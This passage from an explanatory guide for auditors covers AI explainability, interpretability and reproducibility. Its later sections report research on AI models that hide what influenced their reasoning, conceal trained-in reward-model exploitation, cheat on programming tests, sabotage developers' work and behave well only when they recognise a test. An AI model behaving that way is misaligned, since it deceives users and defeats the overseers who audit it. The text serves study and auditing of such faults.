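- They ask people how satisfied they are, which is the cheapest measure and the weakest, since a persuasive explanation can satisfy people without being right.

The results up to 2021 that Phillips and colleagues collected are mixed. In one experiment, people understood an AI agent's actions most accurately when they had two kinds of explanation together. In another, on house prices, people could sometimes predict a model's output better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them. More explanation does not reliably improve understanding, so the lender would have to test its letters on its own applicants. For loan officers, the most informative test cases would be those where the model is wrong, because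 an explanation that makes officers more willing to follow a bad score does harm even if they like it.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods on four real-world datasets. The methods often identified different features as important, and data scientists who ran into such conflicts often used ad hoc rules to choose an explanation.

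Explanations of the applicant's score can differ without anyone having made a mistake. One reasonable method measures the effect of each feature on its own, which gives income +10 and debt −20. Another measures how the score would change if the model lost only that feature, which gives income +5 and debt −25. Shapley values fall in between. All three correctly describe the same four scores, but they measure different effects.

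The methods agree here that income helped, but they would disagree if she had scored 25 instead of 35 with both features known. The first method would still give income +10, while the second would give it −5, because adding her income once her debt was known would lower the score from 30 to 25. Shapley's average would be +2.5. Two analysts could therefore give her opposite answers about whether her income counted in her favour, each supported by calculations.

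A company could run several explanation methods and report the one that makes its model look best. An auditor can limit this by fixing the method and baseline before seeing any results. Agreement between methods is only modest reassurance, because methods with similar assumptions can be wrong in the same way.

Later research on language models has found that tests of explanations also give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on another.

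### Whether a language model's reasoning text gives its reasons

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. In the typical version used by Zaman and Srivastava (2026) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The tester then picks one of the other options at random, adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and asks again. Zaman and Srivastava check the reasoning text only when the model switches to C, since the hint presumably caused the switch.

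Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint and questions from two standard sets. Their main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful passages were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

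Young then gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, on 498 questions. Over 41,832 runs, hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged these hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that made an answer look like their own earlier one, and 53.9% of those in which the user suggested an answer.

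By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers may omit it simply because they are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, an auditor who can read the reasoning may learn of an influence that is hidden from a user who sees only the answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge faithfulness. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A simple search for word patterns rated 74.4% of them faithful, a search combined with language-model judges rated 82.6% faithful, and a single independent model rated 69.7% faithful. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that the models differ when the studies used different judges.

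Zaman and Srivastava make a more basic objection. A short text cannot record everything that happens inside a large model, so a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could use more computation to answer, they mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Hints that the text never mentioned could also affect the answer through the reasoning itself. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omitting a hint doesn't prove a reasoning text unfaithful, but they do not conclude that all such texts are faithful.

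This is a good objection to calling these texts deceptive, but it is less relevant when the aim is to give someone the reasons for a decision. If an explanation leaves out the one fact that changed the outcome, the applicant lacks the reason she needed, whether the omission came from shortening the explanation or from deception.

Most hint tests also put the hint in the user's message, while AI agents increasingly pick up information from emails, files and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, as either a plain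 summary or raw material such as a browsing history.

Across all models, about half of the answers followed the user's leanings. Gema and colleagues then checked how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often with raw material than with a summary. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning text recorded such decisions less often when the evidence came in the user's message.

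This limits what a reviewer can catch. Gema and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the reasoning text as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the evidence had come through a tool.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and whether its answer was right, so a correct answer is not good evidence that the reasoning is faithful. The final step of the reasoning tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as on difficult tasks. A model can often take a hinted answer without working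 anything out, so hint tests may understate how faithful models are on harder problems.

Researchers also test the text by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend much on the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted errors to test whether the reasoning constrains what follows when it is wrong.

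Suppose the lender replaced its scoring model with a language model and sent applicants letters containing an edited version of the model's reasoning. An auditor should treat those letters as justifications until tests show that they give the actual reasons for the decisions. A simple test is to change the postcode on a few hundred applications and rerun each one several times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. If the decisions change with the postcode but the letters still cite debt, applicants are not being given the actual reasons.

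## Interpretability: whether the model's own workings can be followed

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it decides by reading the model itself. An explanation is a separate account produced for an audience, so a lender could send excellent letters explaining the decisions of a model that none of its staff can follow.

NIST defines interpretability differently, as the meaning of a system's output in light of the purpose its designers gave it. Machine-learning researchers usually mean that the model's structure is readable. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's specification on explainability also uses this sense, describing an intrinsically interpretable model as one that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". NIST uses "explainability" for something closer to this, a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation.

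The application's score of 512 points is interpretable in NIST's sense if the loan officer knows what it means, for instance that one in eight borrowers with this score fell behind on payments. A neural network with billions of weights could meet that standard. The machine-learning sense requires that someone can see how the model arrived at 512. Suppose the model is a table of points in which everyone starts at 500, gains two points for each £1,000 of yearly income and loses three for each £1,000 of debt. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £16,000 gets 500 + 60 − 48 = 512, and anyone with the table can see why. From here on, "interpretability" has the machine-learning meaning. An auditor who finds the word in a contract based on NIST's framework should check which meaning the drafters intended.

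### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

ISO/IEC's draft also distinguishes a closed box, which gives outsiders only outputs, from an opaque box, which lacks intrinsic interpretability, and a system can be one without being the other.

| | A person can follow the model | Nobody can follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can inspect it** | A points table on the lender's website | A neural network with downloadable weights |
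| **Outsiders get only outputs** | A points table that the lender keeps secret | A chatbot that people can reach only through a website |

Anyone can read the weights of a downloadable neural network, run it on their own computer and repeat every multiplication. But the weights are billions of numbers with no labels to show which ones deal with debt or postcodes. ISO/IEC's draft notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, so releasing the weights gives people access to the model without making its workings understandable.

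Whether a model is a black box can also depend on who is examining it. Applicants cannot see the lender's secret table, but an auditor with a copy can follow it easily. A copy of the neural network would not be enough for the auditor to follow it, so the lender would have to switch to a simpler model or rely on research into what goes on inside such networks.

### Three senses of a readable model

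Researchers who call a model interpretable may mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three properties: one of the whole model, one of its parts and one of its training procedure.

**Simulatability** means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton argues that this depends more on a model's size than on its type. A points table with 5,000 lines could be harder to follow than a very small neural network. A decision tree that sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions may contain 1,023 questions if it is ten questions deep, although each applicant answers only ten. An analyst could trace any single refusal in a minute but could not keep the whole tree in mind, so an auditor looking for bias across all refusals would need other methods.

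**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Income and debt meet this standard as inputs, but "factor 17", which a vendor blended from forty statistics about a bank account, does not. Readers cannot interpret the weight a model gives even a familiar input without knowing what else is in the model. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

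**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, such as the points table, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even with new data. They cannot give a similar guarantee for modern neural networks. This matters to a lender that retrains its model every month without close supervision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same term to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A downloadable neural network arguably meets that definition, although it does not meet Lipton's.

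The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the properties, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not always hold under Lipton's definitions. A decision tree with three questions about "factor 17" is easy to work through by hand, but its user would not know what the factor measures. An audit criterion should therefore state the property it requires, for example "an analyst can calculate any applicant's score by hand in ten minutes, and every input has a plain-language meaning".

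### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions in fields such as criminal justice and medicine. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one.

Rudin argues that an explanation that approximates another model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the original everywhere, it would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the people who receive an explanation get a wrong one. The argument is convincing for copies of a whole model but less so for narrower claims. For example, "You would have got the loan if you had owed £9,000" can be exactly true without copying anything. Rudin thinks such counterfactuals are not enough either,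 partly because they do not help a decision-maker take account of facts that the model lacks.

She adds that an explanation can predict the outputs correctly and still give the wrong reasons, like the one that cited only income when the lender's model used only postcodes. In her example, an imitation of a model indicates to a judge that the model relies on race, when the model uses only age and criminal record.

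A correct explanation may also leave out too much. A common method for explaining image classifiers highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin gives an example in which the highlights on a photograph of a dog look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". They show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

Her next premise is that people who use a model need to know which facts its output already reflects. For example, a judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious can check a readable model to see whether the risk score already accounts for that.

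Rudin also argues that complicated systems lead to more mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. This is an argument for fewer inputs, however, since a readable table with 130 lines would have the same problem. She also says that someone who adds an explanation to an opaque model has two models to debug, which is a more direct argument against opacity.

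Rudin's last premise is that opaque models usually do not make much better decisions than interpretable ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a credit record. The argument depends on this premise more than on the others, because the drawbacks of opacity would matter less if opaque models did make much better decisions.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

NIST accepts that organisations may face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin calls the necessity of this trade-off a myth. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

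Rudin's own best evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and trying again. Its most accurate models were small and used meaningful features. Rudin also reports that a list of three rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

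Algorithms that build such lists make the trade-off explicit. They look for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. Three rules that get 12% of cases wrong score 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, while eight rules that get 10% wrong score 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, so the algorithm prefers the shorter list. Here the lender would accept two percentage points more error for a model it can read. If three rules were as accurate as eight, it would give up nothing. Which of these happens depends on the data, so the lender has to try it.

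Rudin's evidence is good enough to put the burden of proof on a vendor who wants to sell an opaque credit score. But it covers a limited range of problems, and much of it comes from projects she worked on. She acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where she hopes to build some interpretability into the networks. No list of rules can summarise contracts nearly as well as a chatbot, so an auditor cannot sensibly recommend one for that task.

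She also concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company which charges for each prediction cannot easily profit from three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. This would still help an auditor, who otherwise has to take the vendor's word that the model had to be opaque.

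In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and found that they had little confidence in explanation tools. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend interpretable models where a system's design requires traceable decisions. The sample was small, and only 19 people finished the survey.

### The pneumonia model

Accuracy figures can also hide a serious fault. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma.

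Patients with asthma did die less often, as the hospital records indicated, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given these patients low priority and withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk of death.

People discovered the danger because they could read the model and see that it listed asthma as lowering the risk. Testing the model on more records from the same source would not have revealed this danger, because the rule made its predictions more accurate there. An opaque model trained on the same records could easily have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

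The rule did not show why asthma patients survived, so someone who could read the model but had no medical knowledge might have accepted the rule as a surprising discovery. Auditing an interpretable model therefore requires someone who knows the field as well as someone who knows the mathematics.

An explanation method might have caught this too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. But auditors can read an interpretable model directly, without having to guess what to test for.

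### How researchers look inside neural networks

Neural networks will remain in use wherever nothing simpler works, so researchers have developed ways to study their inner workings. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning, because the model represents each concept with many activations, which it also uses for other concepts.

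A **sparse autoencoder** is meant to untangle them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active. If these are all about unpaid debts, the researchers might label the feature "debt". They can then test the label by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs and watching how the output changes.

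Researchers also trace **circuits**, which are chains of features that affect one another from layer to layer. Suppose a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A proposed circuit might run from a "Dallas" feature through a "Texas" feature to the answer. If researchers replace the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature partway through and the answer changes to Sacramento, the model probably used the "Texas" feature to reach its original answer.

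None of this makes the network intrinsically interpretable. The features come from a second model that only approximates the first, so Rudin's objection about imperfect copies also applies here, and the feature labels are people's guesses. But steering shows whether a feature affects the output, which a list of features alone can't show.

### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether such tools help auditors find a deliberately hidden fault. They further trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The documents described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The researchers then trained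 the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this when questioned. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour.

Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause and more than 90% of the flaws. The main breakthrough was discovering the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main body of training data.

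| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Looked at which features were active on a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Studied features, and supplied the opening words of the model's answers to draw out secrets | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Supplied opening words, and searched the data for names and phrases that came up | 10 |
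| 4 | Outputs only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

Marks and colleagues themselves later showed that the fastest team's result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. They took the sentence that Team 1 had used and ran an ordinary search for training texts with a similar meaning, and one of the invented documents came up as the 20th result. The search did not use the audited model, so Team 1 may have found a convenient way to search the data rather than something hidden in the model.

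Team 3 had the weights but in practice studied the model only through its outputs. Unlike Team 4, it had the training data. Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few for firm comparisons between methods.

Sparse autoencoders did some things that the search could not. When Marks and colleagues gave the model a conversation in which it had put chocolate in a recipe, the features pointed to the documents about reward models, while a search for similar texts usually failed. Steering could also link those features to the odd behaviour, but the effect was often the opposite of what the researchers expected, and they had to choose the settings carefully. They concluded that interpretability can in principle help with such audits, but they would need more blind tests to be confident.

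*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replayed the game with AI agents as auditors and found that interpretability tools and training data search were both key to winning.

### Tests with more models

The game used a single model with a single fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in four ways, varying how the model learned it and how thoroughly they trained the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

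The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it had only an ordinary chat with the audited model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, and it did not use the audited model's internal workings.

Tools that used the model's internals helped only with some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more robustly against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

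Sometimes the tool found the evidence but the agent did not use it. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found relevant features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The features helped more on a model that was biased against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight, though a tool without access to the model's internals reached 15.

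These results come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with planted faults. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that newer ones have surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools more effectively. Faults that develop gradually in ordinary training might also be harder to find than planted ones. For now, an auditor with a limited budget should probably start with extensive behavioural tests and use interpretability tools to follow up suspicions.

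### How developers use these tools before release

Anthropic's audits before release rely heavily on behavioural tests. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind trial of a lighter version of these audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher who read the most suspicious ones sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent itself flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and scores, because the evidence against the other two got lost among the thousands of conversations.

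The saboteur models were not trained to conceal their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a test might behave well during the audit and misbehave afterwards. Behavioural tests cannot easily rule this out, so developers have a reason to examine the model's internals.

Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in a 2026 system card. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and identified features that influenced its behaviour, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also searched the activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying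 so. Researchers then suppressed those signals to see whether the model behaved differently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of internals after the behavioural results, under the reliability of the alignment assessment. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a reason not to depend on that reasoning.

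Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the assessment as one of four grounds for thinking severe and pervasive hidden misalignment very unlikely. The others include experience with earlier models and an analysis of the training process. One of the report's stated limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose the lender has replaced its points table with a language model, and an auditor with full access finds a feature that is active on applications from poor neighbourhoods. This shows only that the model represents something about these applications. If weakening the feature raises the scores of several hundred such applicants without changing other scores, the auditor has good evidence that the feature affects these decisions. Changing the postcodes and rerunning the applications would be a sensible second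 check, since weakening a feature can disturb a model in unintended ways.

The auditor still could not claim to know how the model decides. The feature might account for only a small part of each score, and the model might use neighbourhood in other ways that the sparse autoencoder missed. Under a criterion that requires an interpretable model, the lender would fail even if the auditor had found a hundred such features, because no analyst could follow the model's steps from an application to its score.

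Failing to find a fault is weaker evidence than finding one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in every model they tested, and the agent still missed them in many runs with every tool. An auditor can report which layers, features and prompts they examined and that they found no sign of a given fault, but should not report that the fault is absent. Stating how often the same method has caught planted faults in similar models would help readers judge how much weight to give that result.

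An outside auditor also needs access to do this work. If the developer chooses the features, runs the tests and hands over a summary, the auditor can check the summary against other evidence. But to confirm that the features do what the developer reports, the auditor would have to run the steering tests, or watch someone else run them on inputs the auditor chose.

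## Reproducibility: whether someone else gets the same result

A result is reproducible if another party with the same materials and method gets the same result, within a stated tolerance. The points table from the previous section meets this standard because anyone who enters the same income and debt always gets the same score. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same question even when its operator has switched off every deliberate source of randomness.

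### Reproducibility and replicability

Scientific fields have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, gives each term one definition for all fields. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the original data, code and methods, while replicability means getting consistent results in a new study of the same question, with new data.

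If a second team retrains the lender's model on the same loans with the same code and gets the same scores, it has reproduced the result. Another bank replicates the finding if it studies its own loans and also finds that debt predicts default better than income does.

A failure to reproduce usually counts against the original work more than a failure to replicate does. The National Academies generally expect a computed result to be reproducible when the original data and code are available, but regard a failed replication as more ambiguous and sometimes useful to science. A lender's result may fail to replicate at another bank because the customers are different. But an auditor who cannot reproduce the lender's figures from the lender's own files has found a problem with the files, the figures or the method.

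Some organisations have used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, did so until 2020, when it swapped them to match other fields. An auditor who reads "replicable" in an older computing paper or a contract should check whether it refers to the original data or to new data.

### What the auditor repeats

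"The system is reproducible" is as incomplete as "the system is explainable", because an auditor can try to repeat at least three things.

| What the auditor repeats | For the lender | A possible tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Run one refused application through the model again | The same score and the same decision |
| A test result | Measure again how often the model correctly predicts default | Within half a percentage point |
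| The training | Build the model again from the same loans and code | Scores within one point for 99% of applicants |

A system can be reproducible in one sense but not in another. If the lender kept its model but lost the training data, someone with the model can repeat a score but not the training. A retrained model may also be as accurate as the original but refuse different people.

How closely the results must match matters as much as which results are being reproduced. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) distinguishes between a model that produces identical text every time, one that reaches the same outcome on each task, and one whose overall score stays the same. A stable overall score may be enough for a researcher comparing two models, but an applicant who was refused would want at least the same decision each time.

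### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = e^(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(yⱼ / T)

Here yᵢ is the score of word i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is writing a refusal letter, "debts" scores 2.0, "income" scores 1.9, and no other word comes close. The software picks "debts" about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 73% of the time at 0.1. At zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the word with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

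In practice the scores themselves can change slightly. Each one comes from very long sums, and because computers keep only a limited number of digits, the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme case in which eight numbers have 102 different sums, depending on the order.

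A graphics processor has many cores working at once, and if the software adds up their results as they finish, the order of addition depends on which core is fastest. People often blame this for changes in the order, but Thinking Machines found that it isn't the main cause, because the operations a language model uses to produce text rarely work that way. When the company ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

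The order of the additions depends mostly on how many requests a server processes together in a batch, which it does to save time. Each core can work through a whole sum alone when the batch is large. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order. The same question may therefore produce slightly different scores at three in the morning and at noon.

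The server is still deterministic in one sense, since the same set of requests would give exactly the same answers. But users know only their own request, so the result looks random to them.

These tiny differences usually do not matter. But if "debts" and "income" are almost tied, a difference in a distant decimal place can change which word ranks first. The model chooses each later word based on the earlier ones, so the rest of the letter may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before they answer. Changing the number or type of graphics processors can also change the responses.

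Thinking Machines tested its explanation by rewriting the calculations so that additions happened in the same order for any batch size. At temperature zero, 1,000 runs of one prompt with ordinary software produced 80 different answers, while 1,000 runs with the rewritten calculations all produced the same answer. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in the setup tested, because the variation disappeared when the company changed the suspected cause. But the fix slows the model down. In one of the company's speed tests, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

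### How much the answers vary in practice

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how this kind of variation affects test scores. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

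Individual answers varied more than the scores. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and never used exactly the same words in all ten. Mixtral, an open-weight model, got 75% of these questions right at least once but only 3% right every time. The 72-point gap is the difference between two hypothetical runs, one in which Mixtral by chance gave its best answer to every question and one in which it gave its worst.

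Longer answers were less stable, which makes sense because each extra word is another chance for a near-tie. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its answers did not vary.

Newer models have the same problem. In October 2026, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Each model read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether a device met a requirement. It had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason, and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days.

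None of the 14 combinations of model and service gave identical output every time, and in 12 of them the verdict changed on at least one prompt. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed verdict ranged from 0 to 18 out of 70. For example, on the requirement that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times over five runs.

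The passages cited as evidence were even less stable than the verdicts. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23. An expert who checks a quoted passage could therefore be checking one that another run would not have cited.

These figures show what a customer would experience, but they do not isolate the rounding problem, because most of the services did not let Suzuki switch off the randomness. Eight of the 14 rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. The closest to a clean test was Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature zero without extended reasoning. It changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's, so an auditor cannot tell how stable a model will be even from its exact name.

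Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server, which allowed changing one factor at a time. When the server batched eight simultaneous requests in the ordinary way, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five. Fixing the order of additions eliminated the variation across all 350 outputs, but the work took 18% longer.

The software that read scanned pages and searched for relevant passages could vary, as could the model, so Suzuki made each step deterministic. Suzuki then ran the whole system on 337 documents to produce 776 assessments. The results were identical, byte for byte, when Suzuki interrupted the process, changed the order of the documents, repeated it on another day, or moved it to another machine with the same type of graphics processor. On a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed.

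The US medical-device regulator's draft guidance uses separate terms for these tests. Running a request again under the same conditions tests repeatability, while checking for agreement across specified changes, such as another day or machine, tests reproducibility. The definition used here also requires another party to get the same result, and Suzuki acknowledges that nobody outside the company that built the system has done so yet.

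A few matching runs are limited evidence that an auditor can reproduce an output. If a model departed from its usual answer 45% of the time, five runs would all give that answer about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). To rule out a 5% departure rate with the same confidence (about 95%), the auditor would need 59 matching runs.

### Repeating a test score

A test score can stay almost the same while many of the answers change. Suppose an auditor gives a model the same 500 questions twice. The first time, it gets 410 right, or 82.0%. The second time, it misses 12 of those 410 but gets 8 right that it had missed before, so its score falls to 406, or 81.2%.

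The answers changed on 20 questions (4% of the total), but the score moved by only 0.8 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. Reporting only the scores would make the model look five times as stable as its answers were.

The auditor might also ask whether the model got worse. Only the 20 changed answers can help answer that. If each was equally likely to change for better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur by chance about half the time, so the 12 to 8 split is no evidence of decline. A split of 15 to 5 would deserve a closer look, because one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This comparison is called an exact McNemar test, and Suzuki used it to compare the same model on two services.

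Whether the 4% matters depends on what the model is for. A buyer who wants a rough idea of how good the model is at mathematics can ignore it. But if the 500 questions were loan applications, 20 people would have received a different decision on a second run, even though the average stayed steady.

Much larger differences come from how people run and mark a test. Verma gave one model the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma also marked one set of saved answers using three different rules for finding the final number in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

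*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge. One test treated the first line break as the end of the answer. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded an empty answer. Letting the model finish, and removing its reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

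To repeat a score, an auditor therefore needs the questions, the exact prompts, the length limit, the marking rule and the software that ran the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of papers whose authors had run language models on their own machines but released no code. Only about 36% of these papers named the software that ran the model. In the same study, switching between five programs for running models changed one model's score on a mathematics test by up to 16.6 points.

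### Models that change or disappear

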